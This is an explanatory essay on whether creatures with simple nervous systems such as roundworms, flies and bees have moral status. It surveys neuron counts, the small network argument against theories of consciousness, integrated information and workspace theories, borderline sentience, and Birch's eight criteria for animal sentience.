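# The moral status of simple and complex nervous systems, and whether destroying simple ones for no reason is wrong

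## The question and the simple systems it concerns

Nervous systems range from the 302 nerve cells of a tiny roundworm to the roughly 86 billion of a human. Philosophers disagree about whether a creature at the small end matters morally, whether it matters less than one at the large end, and whether destroying it for no reason is wrong.

Suppose one person sees an ant on a garden path and crushes it underfoot for fun, while another, walking down the same path to fetch the post, steps on an ant without ever knowing it. Most people who see a difference between these cases will think the first person did worse. The ant loses the same thing in both, so the difference has to come from what each person knew, what they were trying to do, and whether they had a decent reason to step there. Whether the death is bad for the ant is a separate question, and its answer is the same in both cases.

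A judgement about the two walkers has to settle both questions, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. Someone can condemn the first walker and still think that the ant doesn't matter morally, perhaps because delight in crushing things is an ugly trait even when the thing crushed is a wind-up toy. Someone can also think that the ant matters a good deal and excuse the second walker, since nobody can inspect every inch of the path while fetching the post.

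### Mattering for one's own sake

The dispute is about moral status, which philosophers usually explain by comparing a person with an object. According to the bioethics chapter *Moral Status*, someone who gratuitously harms a person wrongs that person, but someone who gratuitously destroys a beautiful painting does not wrong the painting. If she acts wrongly, she wrongs the people who have a legitimate claim to it. Sebo, in *Moral Circle Explosion*, draws the same contrast in terms of duties. We may have a duty not to destroy either a painting or a person needlessly, but we owe that duty only to the person, for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* therefore says that an entity has moral status if and only if it matters, to some degree, for its own sake.

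Showing that it is wrong to destroy something therefore does not establish that the thing has moral status. Kant, for instance, thought that animals lack moral status but that people should avoid cruelty to them because it might create habits that lead people to mistreat other humans.

*Moral Status* argues that this sort of explanation is incomplete. Suppose someone beats a wild bird to death without provocation. Nobody owns the bird, so the act damages nobody's property, and nobody else will ever find out, so it offends nobody. The act still seems wrong, and the chapter's explanation is that the bird is the victim. This argument works well against the idea that cruelty is wrong because it upsets onlookers. It works less well against Kant, since a secret beating can coarsen the beater as much as a public one. To resist Kant, one has to add that his explanation gets the order backwards, and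 that beating birds shows a bad character *because* it hurts them. Many people find that obvious for a bird, but it is less obvious for an ant and even less so for a worm.

According to the chapter, an ant would need interests, in the sense of a stake in how things go, to have moral status, as a bird does. On the chapter's analysis, a being has moral status when it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations rest on its interests. A painting fails the first condition because nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it.

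### Feeling, and merely detecting harm

Consciousness is having any experience at all, and sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In principle, a creature could experience colours but never feel anything good or bad, which would make it conscious but not sentient. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without any experience. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthetic, the nerves still respond and the heart may speed up, but the patient feels no pain. A worm that recoils from a hot needle therefore shows nociception, but the recoil doesn't settle whether the worm feels pain.

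Most writers on the subject treat sentience as sufficient for moral status, because a being that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering. If an act would cause suffering, that seems to be a reason against it, whoever the sufferer is, and *Moral Status* finds no good ground for applying that reason to only some sufferers. The main historical rival view made moral status depend on rationality. Sebo reports that philosophers have been moving away from it, partly because it would exclude many human beings who lack advanced language and reason.

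There is much less agreement on whether sentience is *necessary* for moral status. Those who think it is argue that things can go well or badly for a being only from its own point of view, and that a being that feels nothing has no point of view. Others, including defenders of biocentrism (the view that every living thing has moral status), deny that an interest has to be felt. The dispute is about what "good for" means when we say that water is good for a fern. Sentience also does not settle how *much* a being matters, since some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees.

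### How large the systems are

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It sends electrical pulses along its own length and influences other cells. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Most synapses release a chemical, but some neurons also connect directly through gap junctions, which let current flow from cell to cell. A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

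To make such a map, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections under an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from section to section, and people correct the errors. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one female fruit fly, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the central nervous system of a male.

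Tracing also yields an exact count. For most species, biologists use a simpler method: they grind the brain into an even suspension, stain the cell nuclei, count those in a few small samples and scale the result up to the whole brain. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted nuclei and got a figure for the fly over 40 percent higher than the one from tracing. The mouse figure also comes from counting nuclei. Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues (2018), in *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, treat it as fairly secure for the whole brain, but found that any two studies' counts for the same brain region typically differ by a factor of nearly two.

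The common estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains, which supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, suggests between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

The worm's neuron count needs almost no estimation. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* reports that the worm has 20 neurons in the pharynx, the feeding organ, and 282 in the rest of the body, and that their positions and connections are much the same from one worm to the next.

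Total neuron counts also don't show where the neurons are. Only 19 percent of human neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Based on figures in *Arthropod spatial cognition*, about 430,000 of a worker honeybee's neurons, more than half, are in the lobes that process vision.

| Animal | Neurons | Scope of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system | *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* |
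| Fruit fly | 139,255 by tracing; about 199,000 by counting nuclei | Brain | Dorkenwald and colleagues; Raji and Potter |
| Honeybee | About 810,000 (worker); about 1,150,000 (drone) | Brain | *Arthropod spatial cognition* |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Brain | Erö and colleagues |
| Human | About 86 billion, with averages from 61 to 99 billion compatible with the data | Brain | *The uniqueness of the human brain*; Goriely |

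The uncertainty in neuron counts does not change the ordering, since a human has 200 million to 330 million times as many neurons as the worm, depending on the estimate. It does matter for finer comparisons. In *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, Barrett and Godfrey (2026) found that the brains of a solitary desert bee have an average of 1.44 million cells in females and 0.89 million in males, counting neurons and other cells together. Anyone who infers moral importance directly from cell counts would have to say whether the females matter more than the males.

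### Three things "simple" can mean

People who call a nervous system simple may mean that it has few neurons, that its wiring is simple, or that the animal does only a few kinds of thing. These need not go together, as the worm shows.

By neuron count, *C. elegans* is about as simple as an animal with a nervous system gets, but its wiring is more complex. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, mostly did not find the funnel one would expect from simple wiring, in which sensory neurons feed into a smaller set of intermediate neurons (interneurons), which then direct the motor neurons and muscles. Almost every neuron does more than one job. Most interneurons send signals to about as many cells as they receive them from, so they spread information as much as they gather it. Together, 13 little-studied classes of interneuron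 reach 98 percent of the nervous system within two synaptic steps.

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of this animal for almost forty years, but the functions of 26 of its 46 classes of interneuron remain largely unknown. This gap is weaker evidence of complexity than it looks, because researchers understand the circuits for which they have good behavioural tests, such as steering towards a smell, and may simply lack tests for some of the others. The evidence of dense cross-connection comes from the anatomy, so it doesn't depend on these tests.

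Behaviour can come apart from count as well. The smallest insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, less than a tenth of a fruit fly's, and they still fly, mate and search for hosts, as *Arthropod spatial cognition* points out. One of them, a wasp, has only 215 brain neurons with a nucleus. (That is not quite the same as having 215 neurons, since the count leaves out any neuron without a nucleus, so it would be rash to announce that a flying wasp has a smaller nervous system than a worm.)

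Small brains and large ones have different proportions of neuron types. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* compares the honeybee, which has an estimated 960,000 neurons, with a parasitic wasp that has about 37,000. The bee has 26 times as many neurons overall, but only about twice as many that use serotonin and three and a half times as many that use dopamine. Both chemicals adjust how whole circuits respond.

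The excuse "it was only a simple creature" is incomplete unless the speaker says which kind of simplicity they mean and why it should matter.

### The order of the questions

"It was only an ant" has the same trouble. It might mean that ants feel nothing, or that what they feel counts for little, or that an ant loses hardly anything by dying, or that the walker could not reasonably have avoided it. These are four different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next. Taking them in order makes it harder to slide between them:

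1. Can the thing feel?
2. If it can, how much does it count?
3. What does destruction take from it?
4. Is the destruction justified?
5. If it feels nothing, what reasons against destroying it remain?

The second and third are the easiest to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, who both hold, on different grounds, that death is not very bad for most animals. On either view, there is far more reason to save an ordinary adult human than a rabbit. But that could be true even if the two had the same moral status, because the human has more to lose. (McMahan does think their status differs, for other reasons.) Likewise, even if an ant's death is a small loss, it does not follow that its pain, if it has any, is a small matter.

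Hardly anyone can confidently answer yes or no to the first question for a worm or an ant. The middle three questions then have to be about what would follow if the animal might feel something. The fifth stays open too, because the animal may feel nothing.

Five cases recur below. The worm has the smallest nervous system of the five, and one of the best mapped. The fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons and, by Dorkenwald and colleagues' figures, more than 5,000 times as many synapses. It navigates over distances, interacts with other flies and forms long-term memories. The honeybee has several times as many neurons as the fly.

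The fourth case is the neural organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. It consists of real neurons, human ones if the stem cells are human, but it usually has no body or sense organs, so most of the behavioural evidence people rely on with animals is missing.

The simulated worm, by contrast, has behaviour and a body of sorts but no living cells. Programmers take the worm's connectome, write equations for how each neuron responds, and connect the result to a virtual body. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that such models now reproduce specific behaviours of the real animal. They call a model an "emulation" if it reproduces behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail, and a "simulation" if it matches the outputs without necessarily sharing those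 causes. They add that brain models in general still largely leave out neuromodulation, the chemical tuning of circuits by substances such as serotonin and dopamine.

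## Whether feeling begins at some number of neurons or kind of circuit

Anyone who claims that feeling begins at a particular number of neurons has to say what the extra neurons make possible, and the answer will be about how neurons work together. If the number were known, we could find out whether a worm or an ant feels by looking up its neuron count, without watching the animal. But if it were a million, mice would feel, worms and fruit flies would not, and honeybees would be divided, because drones would feel but workers, with about 810,000 neurons, would not. Few people would believe that, and moving the line would only produce the same result for some other pair of animals.

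Most scientific theories of consciousness link it to a kind of wiring or activity. This suggests a threshold based on circuitry rather than the number of neurons, where a creature is conscious if its nervous system contains the right circuit. But the circuit that would qualify is often tiny.

### The small network argument

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) took features that scientists had proposed as the basis of consciousness and worked out how few neurons each one needs.

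One such feature is recurrence, in which signals travel back from later stages of processing to earlier ones as well as forward. Two neurons that connect to each other form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is enough for consciousness, those two neurons are conscious. Another proposed feature is synchrony, in which neurons fire in time with each other, and three interconnected neurons can do that.

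Winner-take-all models need a few more neurons. The neurons compete until the most active one silences its rivals, and the winner and its inputs then keep each other active for a few hundred milliseconds. The smallest version has three competing neurons, three input neurons that each connect to all of them, and perhaps one more that controls the network's vigilance. These seven neurons can learn and hold something in working memory.

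Other theorists think perception occurs in a closed loop between sensing and acting. A thermostat has such a loop, and two neurons in a line can model it. The first neuron senses the temperature and drives the second, which switches the heater on or off. The heater then changes the temperature that the first neuron senses.

The argument has the same form in each case. Someone proposes that a feature is sufficient for consciousness, but a network of fewer than ten neurons has that feature. The network isn't conscious, so the feature isn't sufficient.

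This argument only works against claims that something is sufficient for consciousness. Stephen Grossberg, who proposed the seven-neuron model, held that all conscious states are "resonant" states of this self-sustaining kind, but he did not claim that all resonant states are conscious. The seven neurons are therefore not a counterexample to his claim, although they show that his model leaves something out.

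The argument also depends on the premise that the tiny network feels nothing, which nobody has tested. That intuition is strong for two neurons but weakens as networks grow, and the argument doesn't establish how large a network it applies to. So even if nine neurons can't feel, Herzog and colleagues haven't shown that the worm, with 302, can't either.

### Adding attention, numbers or complexity

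Neither attention nor cognition seems to be enough for feeling, though both are obvious candidates for what the toy networks lack. A modeller can add a simple form of attention just by giving the network one extra input from a second small group of neurons. A pocket calculator performs a cognitive task, finding the square root of 2, better than most people do, presumably without feeling anything. Experiments also suggest that both attention and cognition can occur unconsciously in people.

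If two neurons are too few for feeling, adding more may not be enough. Herzog and colleagues imagine a line of neurons, each connected only to its neighbours. The simplest version has three neurons. A line of ten billion would have about 140 times as many neurons as a mouse, so it would meet any minimum count that a mouse meets. But the longer line only adds more of the same link, and there is no obvious reason why that should produce feeling if three neurons do not. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) makes a similar point with millions of neurons that all do the same thing, which together behave like a single neuron.

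About four in five neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back that helps to coordinate movement. People who lose it move clumsily, but they remain conscious.

The chain shows that the number of neurons alone is not sufficient for feeling. Number may still matter, because a nervous system may need some minimum number of neurons to build whatever structure feeling requires. That minimum would depend on the structure, and it could be lower in a brain that builds the structure more efficiently.

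The remaining possibility is that feeling depends on complexity. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998 that consciousness requires a group of neurons that interacts only loosely with the rest of the network and has many different internal states. Herzog and colleagues claim that a network of nine neurons, in three clusters of three, can meet both conditions.

The proposed index of clustering is high when the connections between clusters are weak, and a modeller can make those connections as weak as they like.

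The rich repertoire takes more work. Let each neuron's state be a string of *p* bits, which might stand for different firing rates or patterns of pulses, so that a neuron has 2^*p* possible states. The three neurons in a cluster then agree on a string one bit at a time, by majority vote. With three voters and two options there is always a majority. The vote on the first bit takes 100 milliseconds, the vote on the second takes 50, and each later vote takes half as long as the one before it. The total time in milliseconds is

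200 × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^*p*) = 200 × (1 − 1/2^*p*),

which stays below 200 however large *p* is. Three neurons can therefore settle on any one of an arbitrarily large number of shared states within a fifth of a second.

This seems right as a criticism of the formal measure, but real neurons could follow the recipe only up to around seven bits, or 128 states. When *p* is 10, the last vote has to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds, and a single electrical pulse in a neuron lasts about one millisecond. The recipe also hides much of the complexity inside the cells, since each "simple" neuron has to distinguish 2^*p* states. Animal neurons may hide complexity in a similar way. If a worm's 302 neurons do a lot of processing inside the cell, their number is a poor guide to how much its nervous system can do.

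### Missing ingredients and tiny minds

One can respond either by denying that the tiny networks are conscious and looking for what they lack, or by accepting that they are conscious, if only barely.

Herzog and colleagues accept that recurrence matters, but prefer to look for what is missing from explanations based on it. People seem to become conscious of a stimulus only several hundred milliseconds after it appears. A single neuron's membrane loses a signal much faster than that, so something has to keep the signal going, and loops can do it. This explains why a conscious brain needs loops, but not why any network with loops should feel. It remains unclear which kind of connectivity, or how much complexity by which mathematical measure, would be sufficient, and why.

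Justifying an extra condition is harder than adding one, since a theorist can always add a condition that excludes two neurons, worms, or everything except primates. A condition chosen only to exclude certain creatures is no evidence about whether they are conscious. Doerig and colleagues add that the new condition may turn out to be the whole explanation. If recurrence occurs throughout the nervous system but produces consciousness only in combination with some further thing, then a theory of consciousness needs to explain that further thing.

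If very small circuits can be conscious, there is no need to look for an extra ingredient that they lack. Victor Lamme, who links consciousness to recurrence, has accepted something like this view, as have defenders of integrated information theory. A worm would be conscious on this view, since two of its neurons would be enough. The view is close to panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is everywhere or nearly everywhere.

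This response makes it hard to explain how small minds combine. Suppose we connect two separate networks of three neurons, each with its own faint consciousness. One mind might replace the two, or the two might continue side by side, as some researchers think happens in patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the halves of the brain. New conscious groups might also form that include neurons from both networks. If every interconnected group counts, the number of minds grows quickly. Six fully interconnected neurons contain 57 different groups of two or more. A human brain would contain an astronomical number of subjects, but each of us seems to have one stream of experience. Doerig and colleagues call this the large network argument.

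Any rule about *which* tiny networks are conscious also goes beyond the data. Researchers study human consciousness by comparing cases in which someone is aware of a thing with cases in which the person processes it without awareness. In a masking experiment, for example, they flash an arrow and follow it with a second shape. If the gap is short, people don't see the arrow, but it still speeds up or slows down their responses. With a gap of the right length, people see the arrow on about half the trials, so experimenters can study what differs in the brain between seeing and not seeing it. Nobody can make this comparison with two neurons. *What is exactly the problem with panpsychism?* (2022) identifies this lack of confirming evidence as the main obstacle to ascribing consciousness to things like photodiodes, simple light sensors often used as the example.

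Someone who accepts that very simple nervous systems can have experiences need not accept that they can suffer. Two neurons might have a slight experience that feels neither good nor bad. A defender of this view would still need to explain separately where pleasure and pain begin.

### Where four structural theories put the worm, the fly and the mouse

The more developed theories attempt to explain which circuit matters and why, but some set much stricter requirements for a nervous system than others.

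The neuroscientist Björn Merker argues that the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, combines signals about an animal's body and its surroundings into a single picture, which the animal uses to choose what to do next. He thinks this is enough for basic experience, even without a cortex.

His evidence comes partly from children born with little or no cortex, who have some abilities that involve consciousness in other people. It also comes from experiments on cats and rodents, which could still orient by sight, defend themselves and play after researchers removed their cortex. This evidence is suggestive, but inferring consciousness from it assumes that these abilities require consciousness in a damaged brain. They may not, since sleepwalkers unlock doors and make snacks, apparently without awareness.

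If a midbrain is enough for feeling, mice can feel. Flies don't have a midbrain, but the neuroethologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2016 that the insect brain performs the same function. A region called the central complex tracks which way the fly is facing and how it is moving, much as part of the vertebrate midbrain handles space, and other insect structures select actions based on memory. Barron and Klein did not extend the claim to nematodes, because they found no good evidence that these worms build a model of themselves in space. Other scientists deny that a midbrain is enough. Brian Key, for instance, holds that feeling depends on cortical structures, which would exclude insects and even fish.

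**A global workspace.** Dehaene and Naccache (2026) begin with the fact that most of what brains do is unconscious. People recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance without attending to how they do it. But at any moment, a small part of this information becomes available across the brain, so a person can talk about it, hold it in mind and use it to solve whatever problem comes up. On their theory, a specific circuit evolved to share information this flexibly, and information becomes conscious when it enters that circuit. Unconscious processes compete for entry, and the circuit broadcasts the winner's information to the rest.

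The supporting evidence includes masking experiments, in which activity spreads further through the cortex when people see the target than when they don't. But people in these experiments have to report what they saw, and reporting also requires the brain to share information widely. The wider spread might therefore reflect what people can report, which could be narrower than what they feel.

A mouse probably has a workspace of some kind, since its cortex has long-range connections between specialised areas. In the worm, Emmons's 13 little-studied classes of interneuron reach nearly the whole nervous system in two steps, which looks like broadcasting if that just means signals spread widely. But Dehaene and Naccache also require holding information and combining it with other thoughts, and the worm's anatomy is no evidence that it can do that. Whether a fly has a workspace depends on how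 much flexibility the theory requires, which the theory doesn't specify.

**Unlimited associative learning.** The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that open-ended learning shows that an animal has everything minimal consciousness requires. Such an animal can learn the value of a new combination of sights, sounds or actions, remember it across a gap in time, revise it, and build on it in further learning. There are more possible associations than it could learn in its lifetime.

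They think an animal can only learn in this way if it can bind features into a whole, attend selectively, integrate information over time, evaluate outcomes and distinguish itself from the world. They base this approach on research into the origin of life, where researchers treat open-ended heredity as a sign that a system already has the other features of a living thing. Since the learning is a marker of feeling, an animal that lacks it may still feel something, and a computer program that learns in this way doesn't necessarily feel anything.

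They find such learning in nearly all vertebrates, some arthropods, including insects such as honeybees, and octopuses and their relatives. The mouse therefore meets their criterion, and the fly probably does too. The worm can associate a smell or a temperature with food, but nobody has shown that its learning is open-ended.

**Integrated information above zero.** Tononi developed integrated information theory after his work with Edelman. He started from features of experience, such as the unity of each experience, and asked what a physical system must be like to have experiences with those features. The theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, to calculate Φ, one divides a system into two parts, cuts the connections running in one direction between them, and measures how much this changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future. One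 repeats this for every possible division, and Φ is the smallest change found.

In a network where signals only run forward, no connection leads from the later neurons back to the earlier ones. A cut in that direction changes nothing, so Φ is zero. When two neurons connect to each other, a cut in either direction removes a working connection, so Φ is above zero. Worms, flies and mice all have neurons connected in loops, so Φ is above zero in all three.

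| Proposed threshold | Roundworm | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A midbrain, or something that does its job | Probably below | Above, if Barron and Klein are right | Above |
| A global workspace | Below, unless any wide spread of signals counts | Unclear | Probably above |
| Unlimited associative learning | Not shown | Probably above | Above |
| Integrated information above zero | Above | Above | Above |

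The theories' agreement that mice can feel is weaker evidence than it looks, because these theorists mostly started from mammals, and many would have considered a theory that excluded mice a failure. Some researchers do accept that exclusion. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, mentions Edmund Rolls, who links consciousness to a part of the prefrontal cortex with a distinctively primate structure. The theories disagree about the very animals whose status is in doubt.

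Experiments have not settled which theory is right. Mudrik (2025) describes the field as fragmented and reports that one can predict which theory a study will support from its methods, without knowing its results. It would therefore be rash to decide whether an ant feels by relying on a single theory from the table.

Birch proposes a standard that doesn't require settling where feeling begins. He calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help them design precautions. He includes all adult vertebrates and adult insects. Nematodes don't qualify for now, but he makes them an "investigation priority" because further research could plausibly change this. He also warns against using brain size as a guide, since a large brain may make an animal more intelligent without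 making it any more able to suffer.

### The argument restated, and the replies

By 2020 the theories had become more detailed. Doerig and colleagues tested 13 of them against four criteria, one of which included the small network argument, and thought that several leading theories still failed that criterion.

They say, for instance, that two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent centre make a global workspace, because the centre receives information, binds it and broadcasts it back. They add that the immune system has something like a broadcasting structure, but workspace theorists don't think immune systems are conscious. Higher-order theories face a similar problem. They hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner also represents being in that state. If any second stage of processing that represents the first is enough, a two-stage computer program is conscious.

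Precise theories often count far too many systems as conscious, including toy networks. A theorist can avoid this by being less exact, say by requiring a "thought" in the ordinary human sense, but then we can't use the theory to work out which other creatures qualify. Doerig and colleagues call this second problem the other systems argument, and they suspect that many theories escape one problem only by running into the other. If they are right, those theories are little help in deciding whether worms are conscious.

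Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, reply that their version is precise enough to exclude toy networks of a few neurons in a hierarchy, because it requires a mechanism that these networks lack. The mechanism must distinguish sensory activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain has generated itself, and meaningful signals from noise. Above all, it must pass its result to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

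This is a good answer to the charge that the theory attributes feeling to seven neurons. But requiring general reasoning almost certainly rules out the worm and puts the fly, and perhaps even a newborn baby, in doubt. Michel and Lau include the requirement because a mechanism that didn't inform beliefs and decisions wouldn't be monitoring reality. That explains what the mechanism is for, but it is less clear why something should need beliefs to feel pain.

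Naccache (2020) replied in defence of workspace theory, which he thinks can solve the problem. A workspace theorist could say that two outlying neurons have no information worth sharing. On this view, a workspace needs many specialised processes that can each use the others' results. That seems a fair reading of the theory, but it replaces a clear line with the question of how many processes are needed and how specialised they must be.

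Defenders of integrated information theory accept that two recurrently connected neurons are conscious. They answer the combination problem by holding that, among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. So if someone gradually strengthened the links between two three-neuron networks, there would be two minds until the whole had a higher Φ than either part, and then there would be one.

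Doerig and colleagues object that a galaxy also integrates information, through gravity, and that the rule for combining minds might leave the whole universe as the only conscious thing. Their reasoning assumes that a larger system always has at least as much Φ as its parts. This seems doubtful, since Φ is measured at the cut that makes the least difference to the system, and a large system with one weak link can score lower than the strongly connected parts on either side of it. Their other objection, that different measures of complexity fit the theory's starting points equally well but give very different results, is harder to answer. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, also argues that the theory fails to quantify consciousness. The rule relies on Φ, so it may pick out the wrong minds if Φ is the wrong measure.

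The theory also gives strange results for large, simple systems. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson argued that, under the theory, a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than a human if built large enough. In his reply, Tononi accepted that a big enough grid of simple logic gates would be conscious even if it did nothing interesting. Whether one sees this as a refutation depends on how much one trusts intuitions about grids, and Tononi can fairly point out that human intuitions didn't evolve to deal with them.

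Doerig and colleagues also object to the theory with the unfolding argument. A network without loops can perform any task that a network with loops performs. One way to build such a network is to copy the neurons into a new layer for each time step. Two neurons that exchange signals for 100 steps become 200 neurons in layers that only pass signals forward, and the outputs are the same. Under integrated information theory, the two are conscious and the 200 are not, although no behavioural test could tell them apart. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) notes that the theory also requires the loops to be physical, so a program that only simulates them would not qualify.

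Doerig and colleagues conclude that experiments can't support such a theory. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and other defenders reply that this assumes a broadly behaviourist or functionalist picture, on which only inputs and outputs count as data. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) similarly objects that most of the criteria treat systems with the same function as equivalent, while the theories being judged are about mechanisms. This is a reasonable defence against the unfolding argument. It is weaker against the small network argument, which doesn't compare two systems with the same function and depends only on whether someone is prepared to believe that two neurons feel.

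### Whether the start is sharp or blurred

All these theories leave open whether consciousness begins at an exact point. Doerig and colleagues note that consciousness seems to come in degrees, from coma and anaesthesia through drowsiness to full alertness, and that anaesthetists use a numerical index of how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. But they say it's unclear how far we can trust the impression that consciousness comes in degrees.

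Part of the difficulty is that less vivid experience is easily confused with a borderline case of experience. A drowsy person has less vivid experience than an alert one, but definitely has some. In a borderline case, there would be no fact about whether there is any experience, as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Experience could vary enormously in richness and still have a sharp start, just as a lamp on a dimmer switch is either giving off some light or none.

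The argument that consciousness has borderline cases is that, on most theories, its physical basis seems to have no sharp boundary. A workspace can share information with more or fewer processes, and learning can be more or less open-ended. Brains also change gradually, both over evolution and as an embryo grows. If consciousness nevertheless starts at a point, then some animal felt something although its nearly identical parents felt nothing, or at some moment in development one more synapse makes the difference. That is possible, but it is hard to see what would be special about that synapse.

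People who think feeling must begin sharply reply that a borderline experience makes no sense. We can picture a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but when we try to picture a borderline experience, we imagine a faint hum or a dim grey blur, which is already an experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends borderline cases, answers that the request is unfair, because to imagine what a borderline case is like we would have to imagine a definite experience, and that wouldn't be borderline. This seems a good answer, though it leaves us with very little grasp of what the borderline cases are.

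The theories differ on whether feeling has a sharp start. Integrated information theory gives it one that isn't arbitrary, since there is a real difference between zero integrated information and any positive amount. In workspace theory, whether a particular sight enters the workspace may be close to all-or-nothing, because the brain's activity either "ignites" or doesn't, but whether an animal has a workspace at all looks like a matter of degree. Ginsburg and Jablonka speculate that certain ancient animals below their line, such as jellyfish, might have had a meaningless buzz of sensation that felt neither good nor bad.

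Whether sentience starts sharply matters for moral status if status depends on sentience. Suppose first that it does start sharply. Then there is a true answer to whether a worm has moral status on this basis, even if nobody ever finds it. Our uncertainty is ordinary ignorance, and it makes sense to ask how likely it is that the worm can suffer. The stakes could still be low at first, because the simplest sentient creature might feel only the faintest discomfort. Whether it would have the same moral status as a human being is a separate dispute.

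If sentience has borderline cases, the worm might be one of them, and then we could not say whether it can suffer even if we understood its nervous system completely. A moral threshold based on sentience would be blurred in the same place. People could still choose a line for practical purposes, or let the reasons for care weaken gradually across the blurred region. But it would be a mistake to treat a borderline creature as if it had, say, a 50 percent chance of being in pain, because harming it would certainly not cause definite pain, while taking a 50 percent chance might.

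Law and medicine often need to draw a line before anyone knows where feeling begins, and Birch proposes ways to do this. He treats human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, and says the line should always follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate and change if the evidence changes. For patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, he would drop the existing diagnostic boundaries and have doctors assume that any of these patients might feel pain. He also denies that abortion becomes wrong when the fetus becomes sentient, because he thinks whether it is wrong depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy.

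## Testing a particular animal, with nematodes and insects as examples

Without an agreed theory of consciousness, researchers can still look for anatomy and behaviour that several theories connect with feeling. According to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, the UK government asked Birch in 2020 to lead a study of which animals it should consider sentient. His team's 2021 report covered octopuses and their relatives as well as crabs, lobsters and shrimps, all of which the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 then recognised as sentient. The team judged each group against eight criteria, which other researchers have since applied to insects and worms.

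### The eight criteria and the score

The criteria focus on pain, mainly because welfare law and earlier experiments did too. An animal meets them if:

1. it has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli;
2. it has brain regions that combine information from different senses;
3. nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions;
4. its own signalling chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they changed how much it hurt;
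5. it trades off harm against reward, for instance by putting up with heat to get better food;
6. it protects an injured part of its body flexibly, for instance by tending or guarding the wound;
7. it learns to associate harm with neutral cues, or learns new ways to avoid harm, and this learning goes beyond the simplest conditioning;
8. it values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured, for instance by learning to go where it can get them.

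The seventh criterion excludes the simplest conditioning, in which a cue and a harmful stimulus overlap in time, because this kind of learning seems to need no awareness. People can learn such links from cues they never consciously see, and a rat's spinal cord can learn them after researchers disconnect it from the brain. Learning across a gap of a second or so is better evidence because awareness seems to help people do it, though Birch calls the human findings inconclusive. Reflexes don't count for a similar reason, since someone who touches a hot stove starts to pull their hand back before they feel pain.

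Robyn Crook's experiment on pygmy octopuses is an example of good evidence for pain. She let octopuses choose between three chambers with different patterns on the walls, then injected some with acetic acid in the chamber they had preferred. The injected octopuses came to avoid that chamber and scraped at the injection site. When Crook gave them a local anaesthetic in another chamber, the scraping stopped, the nerves running from the arm to the brain went quiet, and the animals came to prefer that chamber. She had only seven or eight octopuses in each of her four groups, but these results are what one would predict if the acid hurt and the anaesthetic helped.

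For each criterion, Birch's team discussed the evidence and agreed on a level of confidence that the animals meet it. "Very high" means there is no room for reasonable doubt, "high" means the evidence is strong but not conclusive, and "medium" means the team had concerns about its reliability. "Low" means there is little evidence or it points both ways, and "very low" means the evidence is seriously inadequate or doesn't exist. So the team can have low confidence that an animal nurses its wounds without believing that it probably doesn't.

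The team then counted the criteria that an animal meets with high or very high confidence. Five or more count as strong evidence of sentience, and three or four as substantial evidence. If an animal meets one or none, its sentience is unknown, unless good studies have looked for the other signs and failed to find them, in which case sentience is unlikely. "Strong" here means enough to include the animals in welfare law. It doesn't mean that they are more likely than not to be sentient, because nobody has worked out what probability goes with a given score.

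Counting in this way treats the criteria as equal and separate, but they aren't entirely separate. An animal can't have pathways from its nociceptors to its integrative brain regions unless it has both, so any animal that meets the third criterion also meets the first two. Discovering these pathways can therefore add three points to an animal's score.

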